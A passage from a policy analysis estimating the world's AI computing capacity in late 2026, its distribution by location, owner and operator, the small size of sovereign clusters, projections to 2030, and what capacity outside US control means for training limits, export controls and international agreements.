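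The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues found about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's. They probably found a larger proportion of government systems, because governments publish more about their machines, and this would overstate the share held by countries that rely on public supercomputers. The dataset also excludes small clusters, because a system needed at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system when it opened, which by March 2025 meant about 2,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Pilz and colleagues checked the country shares against other evidence and consider them robust, although adding one large system could shift them.

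The shares also depend on the unit. The American share of 75 per cent and the Chinese share of 15 per cent are for 16-bit arithmetic. In H100e, the same dataset lists 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union, so China has about an eighth of the American total instead of a fifth.

The consultancy Deloitte also uses a 90 per cent figure, but for computing that US and Chinese companies *manage*, wherever it is. A Microsoft data centre in Sweden counts towards Deloitte's figure but not the earlier one. Deloitte attributes its figure to the Oxford study of cloud regions. That study did not weight regions by size, so the figure is probably closer to a share of sites than of chips.

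### How large the world stock is

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million. The difference is well within the uncertainty, since most of the ranges in Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch counts chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) when the chips are delivered, which can be months before they are installed.

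The stock has grown a great deal since then. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times. Applied to the end-2025 stock, that gives:

20 million × 2.6 = 52 million H100e at the end of 2026

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts average growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year, which would bring the total to 66 million H100e. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 large sites had about 12 million H100e in July, or 27 per cent of deployed computing. That implies a world total of 44 million, although the 12 million may include sites still under construction. A reasonable working figure for December 2026 is 50 million. Capacity is growing fast. Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter alone,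 according to Epoch AI, which is more than 80 times JUPITER's capacity.

### Where the chips went

The newest location data come from customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so its exports show where most of them go. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. The remaining 18 per cent is in other countries.

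The rest of the world's 10 per cent share in Pilz and colleagues' study is not directly comparable with its 18 per cent share in the customs data, which include small clusters and use a different unit. The recent trend is probably downward, because the US share of new computing rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). If China took its usual 10 per cent, 12 per cent went elsewhere.

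China's share is the least certain. The country has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are slow. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. If the customs data still place those chips in a transit country such as Malaysia, the 18 per cent is up to 3 points too high at the median estimate. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch's earlier figures for Chinese systems as a lower bound.

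### Who owns them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives figures for three more American owners: 852,000 H100e for CoreWeave, about 550,000 for xAI and 120,000 for Tesla. These three hold nearly 8 per cent of the world total of 20 million H100e, which brings the share of all eight companies to about 79 per cent.

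American companies own 79 per cent of the world's computing, but the United States hosts only 72 per cent, so American-owned chips abroad make up at least 7 per cent of the world total. Subtracting the American-owned share and China's 10 per cent leaves at most 11 per cent for owners from other countries. The true figure is lower, because the remainder includes smaller American cloud companies that Epoch doesn't list separately.

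According to Nvidia's accounts, customers it classes as "sovereign AI" provided 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing, so a rough check puts these customers' share of that year's new computing at about 9 per cent. However, Epoch AI calls "sovereign AI" a marketing term without a clear definition and notes that corporations own most of these projects.

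### The calculation by operator

The review of foreign data-centre projects by Richardson and colleagues supplies the missing step, from location to operator. By investment in AI projects, American companies operate 56 per cent, Chinese companies 0 per cent and identified domestic companies 19 per cent. The other 25 per cent has no identified operator. The formula is:

share without a US operator = share outside the US and China × (1 − US-operated part − Chinese-operated part)

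With Pilz and colleagues' 10 per cent, this gives:

- no identified US operator: 0.10 × (1 − 0.56 − 0) = 4.4 per cent of the world stock
- an identified domestic operator: 0.10 × 0.19 = 1.9 per cent

With the 18 per cent from the 2026 customs data, it gives:

- no identified US operator: 0.18 × 0.44 = 7.9 per cent, or about 4 million H100e
- an identified domestic operator: 0.18 × 0.19 = 3.4 per cent

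The lower result in each pair is also the answer if every unidentified operator turns out to be American.

These results are illustrations, because they multiply a share of chips delivered up to 2026 (18 per cent) by a share of dollars (56 per cent) for projects that governments and companies had built or planned by late 2024. The multiplication works only if the share operated by American companies is the same for chips as for dollars, and nobody has checked that. Since 2024, the Gulf deals have probably raised the American share, while the purchases in South Korea have lowered it. A change of 10 points in the American share would move the 2026 result by 1.8 points.

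### How the answer changes with the question

The table uses the 2026 figures. China's stock is mostly beyond the reach of American operators too, so the last column adds it.

| Question | Outside the US and China | With China added |
|---|---|---|
| Location: is the chip outside the US? | 18% | 28% |
| Owner: is the owner non-American? | At most 11% | At most 21% |
| Operator: is there no identified US operator? | 7.9% | 18% |
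| Operator: is there an identified domestic operator? | 3.4% | Up to 13% |
| Tenant: is the user non-American? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Next delivery: can the owner replace the chip if Washington refuses? | Close to 0% | About 3–5% |
| Chips already delivered: is Washington without a quick way to stop them? | Up to 7.9% | Up to 18% |

No dataset covers the tenants of foreign clusters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five American developers used at the end of 2025, from 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI to 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The estimates total 6.1 million H100e, or 38 per cent of the running stock, but don't separate computing in the United States from computing abroad. A worldwide count of foreign tenants wouldn't measure independence either, because it would include a European bank that rents GPUs in Virginia, even though those GPUs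 are entirely within US reach.

The figure for the next delivery is close to zero because almost every cluster outside China runs on American chips, and the few alternatives mostly come from factories also subject to US law. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers because it has seen no evidence of significant sales abroad. The 3 to 5 per cent in the last column is China's stock minus its Nvidia chips, both legal and smuggled.

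The 7.9 per cent is an upper limit for delivered chips, because BIS can enforce licence conditions on some clusters without an American operator. The share falls towards the next-delivery figure over several years, as chips fail and owners need replacements.

### How much of it is sovereign

Adding up the state-backed systems that have public figures and no American operator gives a far smaller total:

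| Programme | Running in December 2026, H100e |
|---|---|
| South Korea's 2025 purchases | 26,000 |
| JUPITER | 20,000–24,000 |
| Japan (SoftBank, Sakura Internet and ABCI 3.0) | At least 18,000 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 |
| Four Canadian university systems | 1,500 |
| Humain's cloud | Unknown, probably below 35,000 |
| IndiaAI Mission | Unknown, perhaps up to 38,000 |
| Total | About 70,000–150,000 |

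The lower total leaves out Humain and India. The midpoint, 110,000 H100e, is about 0.2 per cent of the world stock. A year earlier, OpenAI alone was using more than ten times the higher total.

The list is incomplete, since CNAS counts about 109 infrastructure projects and many don't disclose their chips. But the missing projects would have to be enormous to bring the total to the 4 million H100e that have no identified American operator. Most of that computing probably belongs to private cloud, telecoms and internet companies. Epoch AI quotes Nvidia as saying its sovereign business comes mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. The public machines in those countries are small, so private companies must be buying most of the chips.

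### Projecting the share to 2030

When one part of a stock grows at a different rate from the whole, its share changes as follows:

share after *t* years = starting share × (yearly growth of the part ÷ yearly growth of the whole)^*t*

For a share to double in five years, the part's annual growth factor has to be about 1.15 times that of the whole, because 1.15 to the fifth power is about 2. The whole is growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

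That pace will probably slow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, expects world AI capacity to rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031, with yearly growth falling from 2.2 times to 1.25 times. If capacity reaches 66 gigawatts at the end of 2026, it would then grow 5.6 times in four years. Chips also do more with each watt. Pilz and colleagues measured an improvement of 1.34 times a year in leading systems, or 3.2 times over four years. Together:

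50 million × 5.6 × 3.2 ≈ 900 million H100e at the end of 2030

This is growth of about 2.1 times a year. If the stock kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would reach about 2 billion, and any fixed amount of sovereign computing would make up less than half as large a share of it.

| Group | December 2026 | Low, 2030 | Middle, 2030 | High, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed systems without a US operator | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
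| All computing outside the US and China without an identified US operator | 7.9% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 14% |

The cases for state-backed systems start from running and contracted capacity:

- **Low:** governments add only South Korea's 2026 purchases and the 20,000 GPUs for Hyundai that a public fund is helping to finance. Counting the latter as B300s, the total is about 0.2 million H100e.
- **Middle:** they also complete Japan's Noetra project, Britain's twentyfold expansion, the EU's gigafactories at their minimum size and the part of Humain's Rubin phase not meant for its US customer. The total is 1.2 million H100e.
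- **High:** the EU fills the gigafactories with Rubins, and Humain installs all 600,000 of its planned chips, counted here as GB300s. The total is about 4.5 million H100e.

The low case is a minimum, since governments will certainly order more chips before 2030. The high case is generous, because it includes some chips that Humain plans to install in the United States. In the middle case, state-backed computing grows elevenfold, but its share of the world stock falls by about two-fifths because that stock grows eighteenfold.

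For the wider group, the low case assumes that 12 per cent of new computing keeps going to countries other than the US and China, as in early 2026. The middle case assumes that the group grows as fast as the world stock, and the high case assumes that it grows 1.15 times as fast each year. All three start from Richardson and colleagues' operator shares. The high case would reach about 51 gigawatts in 2030. Europe 2031 expects only about 59 gigawatts in all countries outside the US and China, so the high case would require American companies to operate almost none of the new data centres there.

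The share also depends on how capacity is measured. Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic, because newer chips have better memory and links. Public clusters with older chips, such as JUPITER, are therefore falling behind faster in agent capacity than in H100e.

### What the published forecasts rest on

Deloitte predicts that companies outside the US and China will "likely double" their 10 per cent share by 2030. It shows no model for this prediction, and its main numerical evidence is that Nvidia expected $20 billion of sovereign sales in 2025, twice the previous year's total. Deloitte also has a commercial interest in the subject, since CNAS lists it as a partner in the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud.

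The prediction is still not absurd. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was growing about 75 per cent a year at the end of 2025. If sovereign sales doubled in a year, their share of that revenue would grow by about 14 per cent, almost exactly the annual rate needed to double a share in five years. Actual sovereign sales seem to have been nearer $30 billion, which further strengthens Deloitte's case. But Nvidia's revenue leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so sovereign buyers can gain a larger share of Nvidia's sales without gaining a larger share of the world's computing. The rise in the US share of new computing in 2026 suggests that something like this is happening.

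Europe 2031 forecasts that in 2031 just under 70 per cent of the world's AI computing will be in the United States, about 15 per cent in China, 5 per cent in Europe and 11 per cent everywhere else. For Europe, it uses a database of existing and announced data centres of at least 10 megawatts and assumes that companies will build most of them. For the rest of the world, it lists almost 24 gigawatts of large projects, including the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. An 11 per cent share would be about 41 gigawatts, so the forecast needs another 17 gigawatts from projects it doesn't list. If American companies still operated 56 per cent of the computing outside the US and China, the remainder, with no identified American operator, would be 7 per cent of the world total, which is close to the middle case.

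Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious policy that would raise Europe's share to 15 per cent, with about 9 points coming from the United States' share. It assumes the world total would stay the same, because factories are already making AI chips at close to full capacity. Europe would therefore have to outbid American buyers for chips.

Pilz and colleagues expect the United States to keep its lead because it dominates cloud computing and chip design, though they don't forecast national shares. They project that the largest single AI supercomputer in 2030 will have 2 million chips and draw 9 gigawatts. Its capacity would be about 20 million H100e, as much as chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and more than four times the high case for all the state-backed systems combined.

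## What capacity outside US control changes for US policy

State-backed clusters without an American operator have about 0.2 per cent of the world's AI computing power. None is large enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time, but most could run one if somebody published its weights. So these clusters do little to undermine a US policy that limits training, but they make it harder to keep a particular country or company from using AI at all.

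### How long a leading training run would take

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. The largest run with a well-known estimate is the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts a leading model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27. That figure is an outsider's guess. The time a cluster needs is:

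days = operations in the run ÷ (H100e × 1.979 × 10^15 × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak 8-bit speed that the run achieves, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Meta trained Llama 3 at about 40 per cent of peak 16-bit speed, or about 20 per cent of peak 8-bit speed, so 20 per cent is a reasonable assumption.

The largest known site abroad without an identified American operator is in Johor. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that it has 584,000 H100e and 473 megawatts of IT power, and lists the owner of the chips as unknown. DayOne, which runs the site, has its headquarters in Singapore. The site is a commercial one, so it doesn't count as a sovereign programme. If all of it worked on one run, it could do:

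584,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.2 × 86,400 ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 operations a day

The Grok 4 run would therefore take 25 days (5 × 10^26 ÷ 2.0 × 10^25), and the Mythos 5 run 65 days. The table gives the same calculation for other clusters.

| Cluster | Operator | H100e | GPT-4 (2 × 10^25) | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) | Mythos 5 (1.3 × 10^27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, US | American | 1,475,000 | 10 hours | 10 days | 26 days |
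| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Singaporean | 584,000 | 1 day | 25 days | 65 days |
| Abu Dhabi, first 200 MW (not yet running) | American | 253,000 | 2 days | 58 days | 150 days |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Chinese | 81,000 | 7 days | 180 days | 470 days |
| JUPITER, Germany | German | 24,000 | 24 days | 610 days | 1,580 days |

The Abu Dhabi figure is a projection from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the Chinese site runs entirely on Huawei chips.

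These times are optimistic for Nusajaya because they assume that its tenants would give up their shares and that the run would work across several buildings and two generations of chips. If utilisation were 10 per cent, the bottom of SK Telecom's range, every time in the table would double. Epoch AI also finds that the computing used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year. If that trend has continued since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a leading run in December 2026 would need about 5 × 10^27 operations and would occupy Nusajaya for eight months.

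Training for longer only partly makes up for having fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would finish with a better model. To match Mythos 5 in nine months, a cluster would need about 141,000 H100 equivalents. The largest state-backed clusters without an American operator have less than a fifth of that.

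The final training run is also only part of the computing needed to develop a model. Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving users, and that most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. A government that borrowed Nusajaya for 65 days would have enough computing for one final run but none for the experiments needed to work out how to make it succeed.

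### Running or adapting an open-weight model

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. Running a model takes far less computing than training it. A model with 33 billion active parameters, like SK Telecom's A.X K1, needs roughly 66 billion operations per token. Even if its chips reached only 5 per cent of their peak speed, Britain's Isambard-AI could produce about 8 million tokens a second with such a model, or 10,000 a day for every person in the country.

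Adapting such a model also takes little compute. Training it further on 10 billion tokens of, say, a country's legal and medical texts takes about 2 × 10^21 operations, which 100 H100s could do in 14 hours.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so a government with a modest cluster can have fairly advanced AI for its ministries, army or intelligence services without training its own models. The cluster also becomes more useful over time, because the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls at least ninefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Washington can slow the arrival of new chips, but it can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

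### A US law that limits or pauses training

If Congress banned training runs above 10^27 operations for two years, the ban's reach over foreign clusters would depend on its wording, because American courts presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

| Cluster | Law on training in the US | Law on US companies anywhere | The same, plus conditions on chip exports |
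|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as user | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Amazon site abroad, rented to a foreign developer | Not covered | Covered if the law includes operators | Covered |
| Nusajaya, rented to a foreign developer | Not covered | Covered only if a US company runs the servers | Covered, but hard to enforce before the next chip order |
| JUPITER | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, but hard to enforce before the next chip order |
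| Huawei Horinger | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered in practice |

The law's reach over American companies abroad would rest on the nationality principle. Lawfare therefore overstates the problem when it says US regulators "don't have jurisdiction" where overseas data centres are being built. They have some jurisdiction over an American company that runs the servers there, though none over the buildings.

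BIS could model the export conditions on its November 2026 rule about Chinese tenants by requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre that hosts a banned run.

Sovereign programmes would barely weaken such a law, because none could do the banned run in nine months. China could weaken it much more. It has about 10 per cent of the world stock, or 5 million H100e, and a tenth of that in one place could match the Mythos 5 run in about 76 days. The argument that a US pause would hand the lead to others therefore applies to China, since France and South Korea are nowhere near being able to take it.

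### Whether American developers would move abroad

If the law covered only training on US soil, an American developer could legally move its runs abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that location matters much less for training than for serving users, because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer during training.

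Developers trying to move work abroad during a pause would have difficulty finding enough chips. Countries other than the United States and China have about 9 million H100e in total, mostly in use and spread over many sites. OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects the Abu Dhabi campus to reach 2 million H100e in about January 2028, when it could do the Mythos 5 run in 19 days. A one-year pause would therefore end before much work could move, while a three-year pause would give developers time to build elsewhere.

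Jesse Marks writes in AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* that American opposition to AI data centres is pushing Silicon Valley to explore moving some of its computing abroad, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE hope to attract it. Marks cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area.

On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries, and said the government would not allow a proposed one in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no details and, according to Daly and Cooper (2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*), had not yet told officials about the plan. The threat is also hard to reconcile with the administration's own Gulf deals, which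 depend on American companies operating in the region. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) puts the value of the Gulf's planned data centres at $153 billion.

A tax on building data centres abroad could even reduce US control. American companies might avoid it by renting computing from G42 or DayOne, becoming tenants in data centres they might otherwise have operated. A tax on all foreign computing would cover these rentals too, but it would also apply to the data centres that serve American companies' customers in Europe and Asia.

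A law that covered American companies everywhere would make moving abroad much harder. A developer would have to become a foreign company, get its weights out of the country and persuade its staff to follow. The November rule removed the export control on model weights, but Congress could restore it, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed how quickly the government can restrict access to a model. Congress could also forbid American citizens to work on banned runs abroad. Some researchers might still leave, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, with most of its customers and computing in the United States, would have little to gain from moving.

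### Which countries an international agreement would need

The number of countries that would have to join depends mostly on where the agreement sets its limit. The table shows the smallest cluster that could exceed each limit within nine months, at 20 per cent utilisation.

| Limit on a training run | Smallest cluster, H100e | Known hosts in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 11,000 | Germany and many others |
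| 5 × 10^26 | 54,000 | The US, China, Malaysia |
| 1.3 × 10^27 | 141,000 | The US, Malaysia, probably China; soon the UAE |
| 2 × 10^28 | 2.2 million | None |

An agreement with a limit of 1.3 × 10^27 could start with four governments. Malaysia would be one of them because, although its state owns none of the chips, its police and regulators are the ones who can enter the building that houses them. Japan would have to join before its Noetra project opens with 243,000 H100e, and Saudi Arabia before Humain and xAI fill their planned site. The EU would matter if its gigafactories installed the newest chips. Most other countries could stay out without doing much harm.

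A training limit of 10^26 FLOP would be far harder to negotiate. JUPITER could exceed it in about four months, and so could many private clusters. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will have been trained with more compute than that by early 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed limit also covers more countries every year as chips improve, and developers could avoid a limit on cluster size by linking several smaller sites.

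Inspectors could find large data centres using satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of Khazna's site in Ajman and xAI's Colossus with what the companies had announced, and found inconsistencies in both. Inspectors would need the operators' records to learn what the chips are computing. At many foreign sites, an American company holds those records, and a host government might reasonably object to an international inspection system that depended on companies answerable to Washington.

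Most current proposals for cooperation have a different aim. In a report for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and colleagues urge democracies to build an AI supply chain together and dominate it. They also want common standards for transparency and incident reporting, which an agreement on limits could use. But a coalition of democracies would leave out China and the UAE, two of the four governments needed for the higher limit.

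### Denying computing to one country or company

Foreign capacity weakens denial more than any other policy, because the target needs only one willing supplier. The target may also not need much computing power. The November rule lets a Chinese company rent up to 757 H100s from one provider without triggering the licence requirement. A training run the size of GPT-4's would take about two years on that many chips, so the rule works fairly well against training large models. It does little to stop the company from adapting an open-weight model, which takes less than a day on 100 chips.

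Enforcement depends on knowing who the customers are. In Johor, American and Chinese companies use the same cluster of industrial parks. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is at a park in Kulai. Epoch AI's researchers couldn't establish who owns the chips at Nusajaya, one of the largest AI data centres in the world. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* argues that Washington can't enforce its existing policies without a scheme to identify customers. The November rule's checks on parent companies provide part of such a scheme.

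The US can also undermine its own export controls by selling chips to China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029. China could then have built data centres in other countries to compete with American ones. Three million H200s is about 25 times the combined size of the state-backed clusters not operated by the US, so a single decision on sales to China could matter much more than all the sovereign programmes together.

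### Whether exports buy influence or use it up

People who favour exports argue that a country running American chips will keep needing American replacements, software and engineers, and will listen to Washington as long as it does. They say refusing to sell would give up that influence and leave the market open to China. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary for economic affairs, took a similar view in December 2025 when he presented Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains, as a way of "ensuring aligned partners build the AI ecosystem of tomorrow" (quoted by Yew and colleagues). Janet Egan's 2025 report for CNAS recommended building secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep either from overtaking the US in computing. Egan also wanted Washington to offer other countries useful AI applications, so that fewer of them would feel they needed their own frontier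 computing.

Critics reply that US influence comes from chips that haven't been delivered yet, and that once the owner has them all, it can ignore American wishes for several years. Brookings warns that host states could even gain "structural leverage" over the United States if American AI companies come to rely on sites abroad, and that this would be hard to undo because moving is so expensive. If OpenAI had 2 million H100e in Abu Dhabi in 2028, more than it used worldwide at the end of 2025, the UAE could threaten to cut the power during a dispute.

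Critics also say that Washington keeps changing the rules. Between January 2025 and November 2026 it announced a worldwide system of caps, dropped it, approved large sales to the Gulf, added five countries to the licence list and threatened to tax American data centres abroad. These changes give buyers good reason to look for other partners. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, expects the uncertainty to give Gulf technology companies an edge.

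The two criticisms lead to different policies. If deliveries use up influence, Washington should sell fewer chips, but if restrictions drive buyers away, it should restrict less. A critic who accepts both can ask for small, regular deliveries on terms that stay the same for years. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has offered such an arrangement.

Much depends on whether buyers can get chips elsewhere. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much fast memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. That weakens the case for selling quickly to keep Huawei out, since Huawei couldn't fill most of the orders. It also weakens the warning that restrictions will make buyers independent, at least for chips, though buyers can more easily change their operators, tenants and investors.

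Malaysia's decision to add an American system to its national AI project is some evidence that supply brings influence, although Washington also offered money. A better test will come in April 2027, when G42's exemption from chip licensing expires. If G42 sells a majority stake to American investors to keep its supply, that will be strong evidence for the exporters' view. The critics' view will gain support if G42 fills its data centres with chips first and then refuses to sell the stake. A large government order for Huawei chips soon after a new US restriction would also support the critics, unless that government was already inclined to buy from Huawei.

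For now, exports seem to give the US considerable influence over what a country does in the next five years but little over what it does next month. A pause or an emergency order would need to work within weeks, and an American operator on site is much more useful for that than the threat to withhold the next shipment.

### What the host countries want

Many host governments want a programme because it limits US control. Yew and colleagues use the political scientist Stephen Krasner's term "Westphalian sovereignty", which means keeping outsiders from exercising authority within a country. By that standard, a cluster that Washington can't switch off is a success. President Macron called technological sovereignty a strategic imperative at the Paris AI summit in 2025, and France has since sought partners in the UAE and India. In their guide to AI for small states, Singapore and Rwanda recommend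 pooling demand and talent with other countries instead of trying to be self-sufficient.

The Gulf states also have a commercial complaint. In AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, Marks explains that they need customers to make their data centres profitable, and that the conditions on American chips limit whom they can serve. European companies are attractive tenants because they raise fewer security concerns than Chinese ones. The Gulf states are also investing in Europe. In June 2026 Abu Dhabi's MGX, Mistral and the French state bank Bpifrance announced plans to expand their data centres in France to as much as 3 gigawatts, with priority access for Mistral. In September the UAE promised Germany a €40 billion investment package that includes about 1 gigawatt of data centres. Nvidia is part of the French venture, so these deals reduce dependence on American cloud companies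 but not on American chips.

Few of these governments are trying to beat the leading American laboratories. The think tank interface notes that Europe has only one leading AI developer, Mistral, and doubts that the gigafactories will find enough customers who want to train frontier models. A European government might therefore accept a high limit on training without losing much, as long as it could still run and adapt models. It would probably ask for guaranteed chip deliveries in return. To agree, Washington would have to give up the threat it relies on most, which is withholding chips.
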